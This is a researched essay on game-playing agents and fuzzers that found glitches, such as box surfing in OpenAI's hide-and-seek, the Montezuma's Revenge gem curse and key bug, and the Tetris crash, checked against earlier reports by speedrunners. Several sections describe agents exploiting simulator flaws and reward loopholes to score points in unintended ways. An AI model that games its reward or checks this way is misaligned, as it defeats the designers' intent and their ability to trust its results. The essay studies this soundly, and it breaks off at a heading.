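OpenAI built a simulated hide-and-seek game for research, which no human community had ever played, and had agents compete in it for hundreds of millions of rounds. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes how the seekers eventually learned to climb onto a box, take hold of it and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The designers had not planned this and did not know it was possible.

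### The rules of the arena

Two teams of one to three agents share a square arena with boxes, ramps and walls. The layout changes from round to round. A program called MuJoCo simulates how everything in the arena moves and collides. A round, or episode, lasts 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move during the first 96, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena.

The agents are simple spheres, although OpenAI's videos show them as cartoon figures. They receive numbers instead of a picture. An agent observes the positions and speeds of objects and other agents within a 135-degree cone in front of it, unless something blocks the view, and 30 sensors around its body measure distances. At each step it can do three things at once:

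- push itself in any horizontal direction and turn
- grab the nearest object within reach, which then moves with it until it lets go
- lock an object in place, after which only its own team can unlock it

The reward depends only on who can see whom. At every step after the preparation phase, each hider receives

r = +1 if all hiders are out of the seekers' sight, and r = −1 otherwise

while each seeker receives −r. An agent can therefore earn anything from −144 to +144 in the 144 steps that count. It loses points if it strays too far outside the play area, but it earns nothing for touching a box, climbing a ramp or building a shelter.

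OpenAI trained the agents through self-play, meaning they improve by playing against each other. One network controls both teams, but each agent acts only on what it has observed itself. The training method, Proximal Policy Optimization, compares the reward that followed an action with an estimate of the expected reward, and makes actions that beat the estimate a little more likely. OpenAI's post about the experiment explains that this estimate can use information about objects the agent cannot see.

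### How one strategy led to the next

Baker and colleagues distinguish six stages. To tell them apart, they tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, because the reward alone only shows which team is ahead. The episode counts are approximate:

| Team | New strategy | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Seekers chase, hiders run away | From the start |
| Hiders | Build shelters from boxes and walls | 25 million |
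| Seekers | Use ramps to get over the walls | 100 million |
| Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers | Surf on boxes | 380 million |
| Hiders | Lock all the boxes first | 458 million |

The last count, almost 390 million, comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts the start of surfing slightly later than the paper does.

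Each strategy made the next one worth learning. A ramp was of little use to the seekers while the hiders ran about in the open. Once the hiders stayed in closed shelters, the seekers earned −1 at nearly every step whatever else they did, so they earned more than usual in a round where one of them used a ramp to get over a wall. Training made such rounds more frequent. The hiders' reward then fell, and for the first time it depended on where the ramps were. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum, a series of increasingly difficult tasks that opponents set each other without a person designing them.

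The hiders needed only about ten million more episodes to deal with the ramps, probably helped by already being able to carry and lock boxes. The researchers thought no new strategies would follow, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. The seekers did find an answer, but it took them another 270 million episodes, about 70% of all the training up to that point.

The seekers respond by using the locked ramps, which they cannot move but can still climb. A seeker brings an unlocked box to a locked ramp at the edge of the arena. The boxes are too high to climb from the floor, so it walks up the ramp to get onto the box. It then grabs the box and moves towards the shelter, taking the box with it. From the top of the box, it can see over the walls and get inside.

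How the first seeker learned to surf is not known, but the reward suggests a likely order. A seeker starts to earn points as soon as it can see a hider, so one that ended up on a box by chance and grabbed it could have earned points from a short ride. Training would then have reinforced the ride first and the preparations later. Surfing also required a loose box next to a locked ramp, which may be why it took so long to appear.

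The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter. The seekers then had no box to ride, so the surfing stopped without any change to the program.

### What the result depended on

Batch size, the amount of play used for each update of the network, made a large difference to training. With the standard batches of 64,000 short stretches of play, the agents took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach the ramp defence, somewhat more than the rounded figures in the table. Larger batches shortened the training time considerably, though the agents needed about as many episodes. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents did not reach the ramp defence within the episodes they were given.

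One plausible reason is that luck has more influence in a small batch on which actions appear to have helped, so a rare success can easily get lost. OpenAI compared batch sizes only up to the ramp defence, so the comparison does not show how much surfing depends on batch size. But a researcher who had trained with a quarter of the standard batch would have seen no surfing, and might have concluded that it was impossible in the arena.

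Fewer stages also appeared when Baker and colleagues reduced the variation in the number of agents, the objects and the layout. A memorised list of moves would be of little use in an arena that keeps changing, so the surfing seekers must have been responding to where the ramps and boxes were.

OpenAI also tested whether agents would learn as much if they were rewarded for novelty instead. It used count-based exploration, which keeps a tally of the situations an agent has been in and rewards it for reaching rare ones. When the tally covered only the positions of the boxes, the agents pushed objects around without any apparent aim. When it covered everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the agents rewarded for novelty did even less with the objects. There are many more unusual arrangements of boxes than useful ones, and a reward for novelty treats them alike, whereas competing against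 seekers favors the arrangements that keep them out.

The agents' skills were of limited use in other tasks. OpenAI tested them in the same simulated world on new tasks, such as locking boxes in a certain order, arranging boxes according to a plan and building a shelter around an object. The agents did slightly better on many of these tasks than agents that started from scratch or had been trained to seek novelty. But even after a little extra training, they could not readily apply the precise box placement they had learned in hide-and-seek to a new task.

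Speaking to Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Marc Toussaint asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to produce the on-the-spot problem solving of humans and other higher animals. The test results look more like fitting agents to a niche, but they concern the agents' skills in general, and none of the tasks tested surfing.

### Why the box moves with the agent

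The agents can surf because of how the simulator moves them. They have no legs, and when one chooses to go forwards, the simulator applies a force to its body. Baker and colleagues explain that this happens whether or not the agent is on the ground. If the agent is holding the box underneath it, the box moves with it.

A person could not travel like this. People walk by pushing backwards against whatever is under their feet. Someone who stands on a crate while holding on to it pushes the crate backwards exactly as hard as it pushes them forwards. Taking the two together, the forces cancel:

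(m₁ + m₂)a = F − F = 0

Here m₁ is the mass of the person, m₂ the mass of the crate, a their shared acceleration and F the force of the push. In the simulator, the force on the agent does not push back on anything. Only the friction f between the box and the floor opposes it:

(m₁ + m₂)a = F − f

If F is larger than f, the agent and the box speed up together, as if the agent had a jet engine on its back.

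Surfing also depends on the rule for grabbing. When an agent grabs a box, the simulator fixes the two together at their current distance and angle. The agent has to be close enough, but the grabbing code does not check whether it is standing on the box.

Neither rule looks like a mistake by itself. Many platform games let the player steer in mid-air by design, and the agents need some way to carry boxes. The programmers overlooked what would happen when the two rules were combined, the kind of gap that the glitch hunter MUGG recommends looking for.

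Surfing counts as a glitch because the movement rule wrongly lets an agent push itself along with nothing to push against. One could object that MuJoCo correctly calculated what followed from the rules it was given, but Baker and colleagues also list surfing among the small inaccuracies in the environment's design that their agents exploited.

### Other faults the agents exploited

Some hiders learned to avoid the game by running out of the arena, using a box as a shield, and continuing to run. A penalty for straying too far from the play area prevents this.

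OpenAI's post shows that both teams also found faults involving ramps. Hiders exploited how the simulation handled contact between objects to force ramps out of the play area, where seekers couldn't use them. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle could launch them into the air.

OpenAI does not explain the ramp tricks in detail. MuJoCo allows bodies to overlap slightly and then pushes them apart, so the tricks may have a similar cause to the wall jump in Super Mario Bros. If so, they are clearer examples of a physics error than surfing is, because the simulation handles contact incorrectly.

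Other surprising strategies were clever play rather than glitches, like DQN's tunnel in Breakout. In a version of the game with food for the hiders to collect, the hiders learned to trap the seekers.

### Flying on a paint can

The most similar glitch found by humans is in Half-Life 2, Valve's 2004 shooting game. Players can pick up many of its loose objects, called props. Speedrunners discovered that they could stand on a prop while carrying it and use it to fly.

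The SourceRuns Wiki, maintained by speedrunners of games built on Valve's Source engine, explains the technique. The player stands on an object while holding it, then jumps. The object follows the player up, so the player can land on it and jump again, gaining height each time. Flat objects with plenty of room to stand on work best. Holding down the forward button usually helps keep the object from slipping out from under the player.

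An older page, SourceRuns Wiki's *Flying*, credits the discovery to the player DemonStrate, who first described it on the forum HL2World. Half-Life 2 Done Quick was the first speedrun to use the trick, with the hero taking off on a can of paint. According to SourceRuns Wiki's *Half-Life 2 Done Quick*, a team started this run in 2004 and finished it on 8 March 2006. People were therefore riding objects they were holding at least 13 years before OpenAI published its experiment.

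The run no longer counts as a record. In 2014 a member of the community, backed by most of the others, accused one of the runners of using a forbidden command that changes the game's speed. The accusation casts doubt on how well the team played, but little doubt on whether flying works. In Kotaku's *Finishing Half-Life 2 In 40 Minutes*, which covers a later run, the players named flying as one of the old engine's two most notable tricks.

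The makers of Half-Life 2 Done Quick objected to people dismissing flying as a glitch like "noclip", a cheat that lets the player pass through walls. They said flying was a skill with many forms to master, including a special technique for descending. It still counts as a glitch under the definition used for the agents, regardless of how much practice it takes.

The wiki is clearer about how to fly than about why it works, but a related trick suggests an explanation. In SourceRuns Wiki's *Prop Boosting*, the player jumps over an object, grabs it and quickly looks up. The object ends up behind the player. As the game pulls it back toward the front, the object pushes the player along. Flying probably relies on the same mechanism. When the player jumps, the position the game pulls the object toward also rises. The object follows and gives the player a higher platform for the next jump.

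Valve's programmers seem to have foreseen part of the problem. The game's code stops players from picking up the object they are standing on. According to SourceRuns Wiki's *Gravity Flying*, players also normally let go of an object automatically when they stand on it. Flying apparently gets around this because the player jumps off again at once.

A later version of the engine made flying much harder. The object tends to drop or turn away, so the player has to grab it again after each jump. Players then tested other objects and found that barrels and supply crates still worked if they placed them the right way round. One player could stay in the air on a barrel for as long as he liked, but only for about five seconds on a recycling bin.

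In both flying and box surfing, a character rides on an object that it is holding, which would be impossible in reality, but the mechanisms are quite different. A surfing agent slides along the floor under its own movement force and never gets higher than the top of its box. A flying player gains height by jumping, which the agents cannot do, and relies on the game to bring the object up. The simulator also fixes the agent firmly to its box, whereas a player who holds down the forward button for too long shoots off the front of the object.

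The likeness is therefore loose. It is also poorly documented, because almost everything known about flying comes from the players' own wiki, which does not trace the cause in the game's code. Players had clearly thought of standing on the things they carry and had worked out how to use the idea, but it would be wrong to call box surfing a rediscovery of flying.

### What the designers' surprise is worth

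Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected box surfing, and OpenAI admits that it did not know its environment allowed some of the strategies. Their surprise shows what a few researchers failed to foresee in an arena they had built to study something else. Nobody had competed for records there or searched it for glitches, so box surfing counts as a first find only because there was no human record to compare it with. Q\*bert, by contrast, had human players who could have missed a glitch.

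Experienced human glitch hunters might have found box surfing quickly, in far fewer than the 380 million rounds the agents played. Someone who had flown across Half-Life 2 on a paint can would have had good reason to try climbing onto a box and grabbing it. A researcher could test this guess, because OpenAI has published the code for the arena. The test would involve adding controls for human players and timing how long glitch hunters who have never heard of the experiment take to find the trick.

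## Which glitches did agents find that players already knew?

Programs rediscovered three glitches that players already knew: an endless supply of gems in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a garbled extra level in Super Mario Bros. and the spike jump in Celeste. The programs found them by search alone, without a trained policy. It is easier to check whether players already knew a glitch in games that people have played for decades than in OpenAI's hide-and-seek arena, where nobody had played before the agents did.

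### How Go-Explore searches

In Montezuma's Revenge (1984), the player guides an explorer through a temple full of monsters, laser gates and lava, and has to find keys that unlock the way to a treasure room at the end of each level. An agent may need hundreds of precise actions to get from one reward to the next, so one that starts with random play has very little to learn from. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that standard agents had scored at most 2,500 points, even after as many as 22 billion frames.

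Agents that also received a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations did better, and the best of them averaged about 11,500 points. Ecoffet and colleagues suspected two weaknesses in this approach. An agent may leave an area half explored and then have no incentive to go back, because it has already used up the novelty reward along the way there. It also keeps taking random actions while trying to return somewhere. If one action in a hundred is random, the agent completes a 500-step route without a random step only about once in 150 attempts.

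Go-Explore instead keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, and always returns to one of them before it starts experimenting. To decide whether a situation is new, it shrinks the screen image to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey. All images that look the same after this belong to one "cell". The archive starts with a single cell, the beginning of the game, and the program repeats four steps:

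1. Choose a cell from the archive.
2. Return to it by loading a saved state of the emulator.
3. Press buttons at random for 100 decisions, just under seven seconds of play, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, along with the route that led to them. If a cell is already there, replace its old route if the new one has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps.

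The choice in the first step is random but favours neglected cells. Go-Explore keeps three counts for each cell: how often it has chosen the cell, how often it has visited it, and how often it has chosen it since this last led to a new or better cell. Each count v contributes

w × (1 / (v + 0.001))ᵖ + 0.00001

to the cell's weight, where w and p are fixed numbers that determine how much the count matters. A cell's chance of selection is its share of the total weight. The small number at the end ensures that no cell's chance ever drops to zero.

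This phase uses no neural network, so it is a fuzzer rather than a learning agent. Makers of tool-assisted speedruns also use save states. Ecoffet and colleagues trained a network only in a second phase. It learned to score as well as the best routes even when the emulator delayed the start and sometimes repeated an action.

### An endless supply of gems

In the treasure room, the player normally has a few seconds to collect treasure before a timer runs out and Panama Joe falls through the floor into the next level, according to *Submission #6398* (Lobsterzelda, 2019), the notes to a tool-assisted run of the Atari 2600 version.

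Atari Compendium's *MONTEZUMA'S REVENGE* explains how to keep the floor from giving way. On entering the room, the player keeps pushing against the right-hand side, where Panama Joe came in, until the music stops. The player can then collect treasure indefinitely, even enough to send the score counter past a million and back to zero. Players call the trick a "curse" because it leaves no way out of the room.

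The cause in the game's code is not known. The instructions suggest that the game drops Panama Joe only at the moment the music ends, and that pushing against the wall keeps it from doing so.

Ecoffet and colleagues ran the search 100 times, each for 1.2 billion frames, or about 231 days of continuous play. The search completed the first level in 57 runs, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used the curse. Each of these 51 runs also contained a route that went on to the next level normally, but that route scored less than staying to collect gems worth 1,000 points each.

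Go-Explore's way of pressing buttons at random suits this glitch. The program makes 15 decisions a second, so holding a direction for three seconds means repeating it 44 times. With a 95% chance of repetition, this happens in about one case in ten:

0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.10

If the program chose afresh each time from the Atari's 18 possible actions, it would practically never hold one direction for that long.

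Go-Explore's archive rules probably also helped it exploit the curse. When it finds a higher-scoring route to a cell, it resets two of the cell's three counts, which makes it more likely to choose that cell again. Under the curse, every gem raises the score while Panama Joe remains in the same room, so Go-Explore keeps finding higher-scoring routes to the same cells and returning to them.

Changing these rules changed what Go-Explore found. In a second version, the cells recorded Panama Joe's position, room, level and keys, and the search preferred cells on the highest level it had reached. None of its highest-scoring routes used the curse. The glitch was still in the game, but the search spent most of its time elsewhere. These runs completed about nine levels on average and scored 148,220 points, compared with 57,439 for the version that had only the shrunken images.

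No trained policy learned the curse either, because Ecoffet and colleagues removed the routes that used it before training the network. They discarded every route that ended on a lower level than the best one in the archive, and a route stuck in the treasure room can never reach the next level.

### Who knew about the curse first?

The players' instructions are undated, but there is good evidence that they came first. Ecoffet and colleagues call the curse a "little-known bug" and cite the Atari Compendium's list of tricks, which they date to 2018. They announced Go-Explore in November of that year. The citation alone does not prove that the entry predates the program's discovery, since someone could have added it after the announcement.

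The agent probably rediscovered the curse after a player had found it. Atari Compendium's *ATARI Easter egg list* states that it credits only the earliest published account it knows of, and it names a player, Enrique Rodriguez, for the curse. The Compendium also credits programs when it considers them first, as it did with the Freiburg agent's variant of the top jump in Q\*bert. The year in which Rodriguez found the curse is unknown.

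Atarimania's *Montezuma's Revenge* page gives the instructions in nearly the same words. One site may have copied from the other, so the two don't count as independent records.

Players had little use for the curse, which may be why so few had heard of it. A speedrunner gains nothing from a trick that makes it impossible to leave the first level. A player after a high score would gain a great deal, but Atari Compendium's *ATARI VCS/2600 Scoreboard* bans glitches and refers players to the list of tricks to see what they must avoid. Without such a ban, the record for Montezuma's Revenge would mostly depend on how long players were willing to keep collecting gems. The record stood at 1,342,100 points in October 2025, and a player under the curse could beat it by collecting 1,343 gems.

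The researchers and players excluded the same trick for much the same reason. Without it, Go-Explore's best trained policy scored 18,003,200 points by completing 1,441 levels.

Programs have also exploited bugs other than the curse in this game. *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018) and *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) both describe bugs that the researchers believed nobody had reported.

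### Dying to save time

A later version of Go-Explore learned another trick that players knew. When Panama Joe dies, he reappears where he entered the room. Ecoffet and colleagues ended every game of Montezuma's Revenge at the first lost life, partly to make it easier to track which room Joe was in. They saw no harm in this because they considered losing a life "a strict waste of time" in this game.

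In Lobsterzelda's run, submitted in May 2019, Panama Joe dies on purpose at five points to save time. In the first room, he dies right after taking the key because that is quicker than returning to the entrance, an idea Lobsterzelda credits to another player, Spikestuff. Later, he collects a key where he cannot climb straight back up, and dying saves him a detour through two other rooms.

*First return, then explore* (2020) describes a version of Go-Explore in which a trained policy plays its way back to a cell instead of loading a saved state. Losing a life carried no penalty, and the policy learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. The researchers then ended the game at the first death for this version too. Their copy of the game had a separate bug that kept an agent on its last life from advancing to the next level, and the policy often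 reached the treasure room with no extra lives left.

Dying to save time is a death warp, so it counts as an unplanned use of the rules rather than a glitch. It is still the clearest case in this game of a learning agent rediscovering a trick, because the trick was part of a trained policy and not just a recorded route. A person chose the deaths in the tool-assisted run by comparing routes, whereas the policy learned to die because it was rewarded for arriving and nothing in the reward favored staying alive.

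### A fuzzer on Nintendo games

Antithesis, a company that sells automated software testing, has used Nintendo games for years to develop its fuzzer. Its accounts of the results also serve as advertising for the product. They include videos, maps and some details of the method, but no figures on how many runs failed. The videos are reasonable evidence that the fuzzer reached a given place at least once, but the company is the only source for how little help it needed.

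The fuzzer's inputs are close to random. According to TestFlows' *Testing Super Mario Using a Behavior Model Autonomously (Part 1)*, in which another developer of testing software imitates the method, the program has about a 10% chance of switching each button on or off in each frame. A button therefore stays on or off for an average of ten frames, or a sixth of a second. This is closer to human play than choosing new buttons every frame, because players tend to hold one button while tapping another. But the program would keep pressing right for a full second only about once in 550 attempts, and Mario would soon walk into an enemy or fall into a pit.

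Like Go-Explore, the fuzzer makes progress by storing states and continuing from them. It sorts the states by the character's position on the map and tries to explore from each position equally. For Super Mario Bros., Antithesis gave it three hints, which were the memory locations of Mario's horizontal position, his vertical position and the current level. With these, the company reports, the fuzzer took about 45 minutes on a 2018 workstation processor to find a way to complete the game. With the same settings, it also got most of the way through an extremely difficult fan-made version.

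Antithesis's fuzzer moved Mario through walls and reached the Minus World. Players get there by slipping through a wall near the end of World 1-2 and entering a pipe before the game has set the pipe's proper destination. The game then loads a level labeled "World -1". Antithesis assumes its readers have been wondering about the Minus World all along, which makes sense only if the glitch was already famous.

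The three hints may have helped with this too. A program that sorts states by level and position counts a level with an unfamiliar number as new, even if it brings no points.

The imitation by TestFlows played a remake of Super Mario Bros. with only four levels. In the last level, Mario touched a rotating bar of fire, turned invisible and passed all the remaining obstacles unharmed. TestFlows suspected the cause was running the game at five times its normal speed. This glitch has no counterpart in the records that players keep for Nintendo's game, because it occurred in a remake and may have been caused by the testing itself.

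### Leaving the map in Metroid

The fuzzer needed more help with Metroid (1986), in which the heroine Samus explores a large underground world. According to Antithesis, the fuzzer got stuck at a red door that opens only after five missile hits. It had collected missiles but always used them up before reaching the door, because a program that presses buttons at random rarely goes long without pressing fire.

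Antithesis set the fuzzer to favor the state with the most missiles whenever several states shared a position, because treating every missile count at every position as a separate state would have produced far too many states. Samus soon got through the door. Antithesis added similar preferences for more health and for weaker bosses, and the fuzzer eventually completed the game. It also learned to stay where weak enemies kept appearing and collect the health and missiles they dropped.

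Even before this change, the fuzzer could get past the red door by exploiting glitches. Antithesis reports three other feats that look like speedrunning, but only some are rediscovered glitches.

Antithesis's fuzzer found bomb-jumping, which the company describes as a favourite speedrunning technique. Samus drops a bomb, lets the explosion lift her and repeats this in mid-air to gain height. In the boss Kraid's lair, the fuzzer used it to reach places earlier than the designers intended. Antithesis lists this among the bugs, but it may just be a clever use of the game's normal rules.

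The fuzzer also used a glitch to pass through walls and leave the map more or less at will. Antithesis staff could see this on a map of the places Samus had visited, because it showed a room that did not exist in the game. Antithesis does not describe how she got through the walls, so there is no way to tell whether the fuzzer used a trick that players had documented or a different one with the same result.

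In the third feat, the fuzzer guessed a Metroid password that gave Samus several major power-ups. Players enter passwords before play begins to continue an earlier game, and they have long known some that give power-ups. GameSpot's *The Greatest Easter Eggs In Gaming* calls the "Justin Bailey" code famous, although Antithesis does not say which password its fuzzer entered. Guessing a valid password isn't a glitch, since the game responds as intended. Antithesis considered it cheating and discarded the run.

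These results cover triggering and repeating errors much better than recognising them. The fuzzer triggered the errors and can repeat any of them exactly, because Antithesis runs the games so that the same inputs always produce the same result. People looked at the map of Metroid and recognised that a room should not have been there.

### The spike jump from random buttons

The spike jump in Celeste needed an even simpler setup. The player dashes upwards through a row of spikes unharmed and touches the floor there, which restores the character's ability to dash in mid-air. The player can then jump off and dash across the rest of the spikes.

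Cook and colleagues built a random searcher that rediscovered the trick, although it did not learn from its failures or build on its best attempts. After trying each file of button presses, it reset the level and started again with a new file.

The researchers had made the task easier. They used Celeste Tech Training, a game that teaches speedrunning techniques, and modified it to return immediately to a level for practising the spike jump. They had already programmed the jump by hand in another test, so they knew that it was possible and where it would be useful. The program did not have to search a whole game for places where a glitch might occur.

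Choosing new inputs only every fifth frame also made the search much smaller. The simulated console has six buttons, so if any combination is allowed, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible inputs at each step. With new inputs every fifth frame, a 50-frame file has 64¹⁰ possible input sequences instead of 64⁵⁰.

That is still about a billion billion files, so a program that picks them at random can succeed after a short series of tries only if a great many of them contain the jump. The result shows that the spike jump is easy to find by chance from the right starting point. It does not show how long the program would take to find a trick that works only on one particular frame.

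Players found the spike jump first, because the experiment used their own training game. Cook and colleagues warn that rediscovering a known glitch is not the same as glitch hunting. If there were another way across the spikes, their program would probably keep finding the spike jump instead. Forbidding the jump would be difficult because a player can vary the timing or add useless button presses, and a rule that excludes one version may allow others.

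They suggest changing the goal instead. The program could accept only files that cross the spikes faster than the known trick. Or researchers could build levels that nobody knows how to beat, so any file that reaches the end must contain something new.

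## Which glitches did agents find first?

The Q\*bert point bug has the strongest evidence of being found first by an agent, because players discussed it at length and nobody produced an earlier record. The other candidates have had much less scrutiny. The main one is a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that turns a key into points. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* describes it as "previously undocumented" but does not explain how this was checked.

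To test a claim that an agent found a glitch first, someone has to search players' bug lists and forums for the same version of the game, then try the glitch on the original hardware. They also have to check whether the error is in the game, the emulator, or the extra software that researchers use to turn a game into a training task.

### The search that found the middle-room bug

The Google program, GowU (short for Go-With-Uncertainty), plays many copies of a game at once and keeps moving them to wherever one of them has done best. For Montezuma's Revenge it runs 128 copies in four groups of 32 and repeats these steps:

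1. Each copy picks an action at random and holds it for 5 to 15 decisions, with a 20% chance at each decision of playing another random action instead. It stops early if it scores or dies.
2. In each group, the surviving copy with the highest score wins. If several copies have the same score, the one with the least familiar screen wins.
3. Copies that died restart from the winner's position, while the other survivors carry on from where they are. If the whole group died, each copy goes back one to three saved positions along its own route.
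4. After 10 to 20 rounds, the whole group moves to its winner's position. If another group has a higher score, the group moves to the overall winner's position instead.

GowU uses two neural networks to measure how familiar a screen is. One has random weights that never change. The other trains on screens from the search and tries to predict the fixed network's output. The unfamiliarity of a screen s is the size of the error,

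U(s) = ‖g(s) − f(s)‖²

where f(s) is the output of the fixed network and g(s) the prediction. The error shrinks for screens that come up often and stays large for new ones. When the researchers picked winners at random from the survivors instead, the search never completed the first level.

The full version of GowU ran 100 times, each for 400 million frames, or about 77 days of continuous play. GowU trains no policy during this search, so it is a fuzzer rather than a learning agent, even though it learns which screens are familiar.

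### Turning a key into points

The bug occurs in the middle room of each level, which contains a torch and a skull that rolls along a platform. Panama Joe hangs on the rope on the right, jumps left and touches the skull's platform. If he is carrying a key, it disappears and the score goes up. The same thing happens when he unlocks a door, so the game may be treating the platform as a door, but the researchers do not give a cause.

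The program can exploit the bug any number of times because the key in the first room comes back after a while. Each time, it fetches the key, returns to the rope and collects the points again.

GowU is particularly vulnerable to a loop like this because it always ranks copies by score before unfamiliarity. A copy that has gone round the loop once more ranks above a copy that has just reached a new room without scoring. The rest of the group then moves to the higher-ranked copy's position, and groups with lower scores follow. Go-Explore was less vulnerable to the treasure-room curse because its archive also kept the lower-scoring routes that led to the next level.

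The researchers blocked the bug without changing the game. Whenever a copy scored, the program compared a 20-by-20-pixel patch with stored images of the middle room. If they matched, the program checked the area around the rope in the last four frames for a sudden movement, which suggested that Panama Joe had just jumped off. It then treated the copy as dead, so that the copy could not win the round, and restarted it from the winner's position. The check relied only on how the bug looked, so the researchers could write it without knowing its cause in the code.

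They took a separate precaution against the treasure-room curse. After the search, they used the best routes to train networks to play the game, and they discarded any test game with at least 30 consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points. They call the curse "well-known", although the makers of Go-Explore had called it "little-known" in 2019.

### Looking for earlier reports

Atari Compendium's list of tricks and bugs for the Atari 2600 version has no entry for turning keys into points, though it shows that players had studied the game's rooms closely. One room has an exit that nobody can reach. A player called Luc Pycke modified the program in an emulator to put Panama Joe on the far side of the room, and found that an invisible wall blocks the way out.

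The closest match is a comment that a visitor called Brian left on Atarimania in February 2010. Brian wrote that the character gets stuck at the top of the screen when he enters the room to get the torch. This is the same room, but Brian does not mention a key, a rope or any points. GowU's bug also differs in that Panama Joe can walk away and fetch another key. Brian probably ran into a different error, or had a faulty cartridge.

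The makers of tool-assisted speedruns might also have come across the bug, since they go through a game frame by frame. In *Submission #6408*, DrD2k9 (2019) collected every item in the game, which meant visiting the torch room. DrD2k9 found that Panama Joe gets further by climbing a ladder for one frame and immediately coming down again than by continuing to walk. In one room on level 3, this gets him to a disappearing floor in time to reach a sword. Lobsterzelda notes that a glitch from two other versions, which lets the player climb into mid-air at the end of a ladder, does not work on the Atari 2600.

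Neither of them mentions the middle-room bug, but this is weak evidence that they had never seen it, because a player trying to save time has no use for a trick that consumes a key.

Reports about the version of Montezuma's Revenge for Atari's 8-bit computers could easily be mistaken for earlier reports of the middle-room bug, but the Atari 2600 version is a different program. DavidMil (2017), in *back to montezumas revenge*, discussed a bug in one room of the 8-bit version, and another player explained that it exists in a prototype cartridge and a British tape release but not in the American disk releases. Atari Compendium's page on the 8-bit version also mentions a glitch that raises the maximum score far beyond what is normally possible.

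The middle-room bug counts as a first find for now, though an older forum post describing it could still turn up. The researchers do not report testing it on a real console. A player with the cartridge could probably do so in a few minutes by taking a key to the middle room and jumping off the rope. The timing is unlikely to be very strict, because GowU could still use the bug even though the emulator randomly repeated a quarter of its actions.

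### The key that reappears

The reappearing key had already surprised researchers eight years earlier. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, recorded one game of 71,500 points with a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. They started their agent near the end of the recording. Each time at least a fifth of its attempts matched the recorded score from that point on, they moved the starting point back a little, until the agent was playing the whole game.

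Learning the last choice in a sequence first, then the one before it, and so on, avoids a long wait for the first reward. Suppose an agent must make N correct choices in a row, each between two actions, and one mistake sends it back to the start. Random play needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to succeed once, while learning backward from the last choice takes on the order of N² steps. For N = 20, that is about 400 steps instead of a million.

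The trained agent scored 74,500 points. It mostly followed the recording, but just under nine minutes in, it picked up a key that had reappeared and continued differently.

Salimans and Chen call this "a feature of the game that was unknown to us", but *atari reset*, the page for their published code, attributes it to "a flaw in the emulator". If that were right, the key would not come back on a real console.

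The Google researchers consider the returning key in the first room a feature, because the player sometimes has to use it several times to complete a level. The tool-assisted runs suggest that this depends on the route. Lobsterzelda finished all three levels in about three minutes, and needed only the first room's key and two of the three others on each level. When feos, who reviewed DrD2k9's run, replayed the inputs for level 3 on level 4, the items were in the same places. A player who plans well can apparently finish these levels without the key returning, but one who has used keys on the wrong doors could get stuck, which would be a good reason for the designers to bring it back.

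The reappearing key is therefore most likely part of the design. The agent used a rule that its makers did not know, much as DQN did when it dug tunnels in Breakout. Some networks trained on GowU's routes relied on the rule more heavily, walking back and forth between the first room and the next until the key returned. This was sometimes quicker than collecting keys from distant rooms.

Agents can get stuck collecting objects that reappear, even when no glitch is involved. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, trained an agent on Bank Heist, where bonuses reappear whenever the player changes level. The agent learned to collect the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. They saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

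### Who found the Tetris crash?

In 2021 a program called StackRabbit reached level 237 of Tetris for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), and the game crashed. People had found the glitch in the game's code years before StackRabbit triggered it. In December 2023 the thirteen-year-old player Blue Scuti reached level 157, cleared more than 1,500 lines and became the first person known to have crashed the game by playing it.

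According to biggiemac42, in *Looking Beyond the NES Tetris Game Crash*, the owner of meatfighter.com published an analysis of the game's code in 2014 that described the crash and a way to prevent it. The owner also wrote a program to play the game and calculated that it would last an average of about 2.9 billion pieces. It could last that long only because a script prevented the crash by changing the scoring.

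The crash occurs when one part of the game starts using memory that another part still needs. Large additions to the score cause it. A player who clears four lines at once on level L receives

1,200 × (L + 1)

points, which comes to 1,200 on level 0 and 307,200 on level 255. The programmers had little reason to test such high levels. From level 29 the pieces fall so fast that players long considered the game unplayable.

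Players have since worked out from the code where the unmodified game can crash:

| Levels | When the game can crash |
|---|---|
| 155 | When the player clears a single line to enter the level |
| 156 | About a 4% chance for each single line |
| 157 | When the player clears a single line |
| 166 to 173 | When the player clears several lines at once |
| 174 to 246 | No risk |
| 247 to 255 | When a piece lands |

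Level 249 is especially dangerous because most pieces there carry a risk of more than 50% unless the player pushes them down or turns off the next-piece preview.

StackRabbit's game crashed at level 237, in a range where the original game does not crash. The program was playing a modified copy, which presumably changed where the crash could occur. The analysis of the code, rather than StackRabbit's run, therefore showed where players of the original game could encounter a crash. Two weeks after Blue Scuti's game, the player Fractal161 crashed the game at the earliest possible point, on entering level 155.

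StackRabbit relies mainly on search. It tries possible placements for the pieces it can see and chooses the one that leads to the best-rated stack. Its programmer, Greg Cannon, computed some of these ratings in advance, refining them over many rounds, which is a form of learning. But the program was designed to stack pieces well and keep playing, so it crashed the game without having learned to do so.

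An agent was therefore not the first to find the Tetris crash. An explanation of the crash was also available nine years before a person triggered it in ordinary play, which reverses the usual order of discovery.

### Exploits without names

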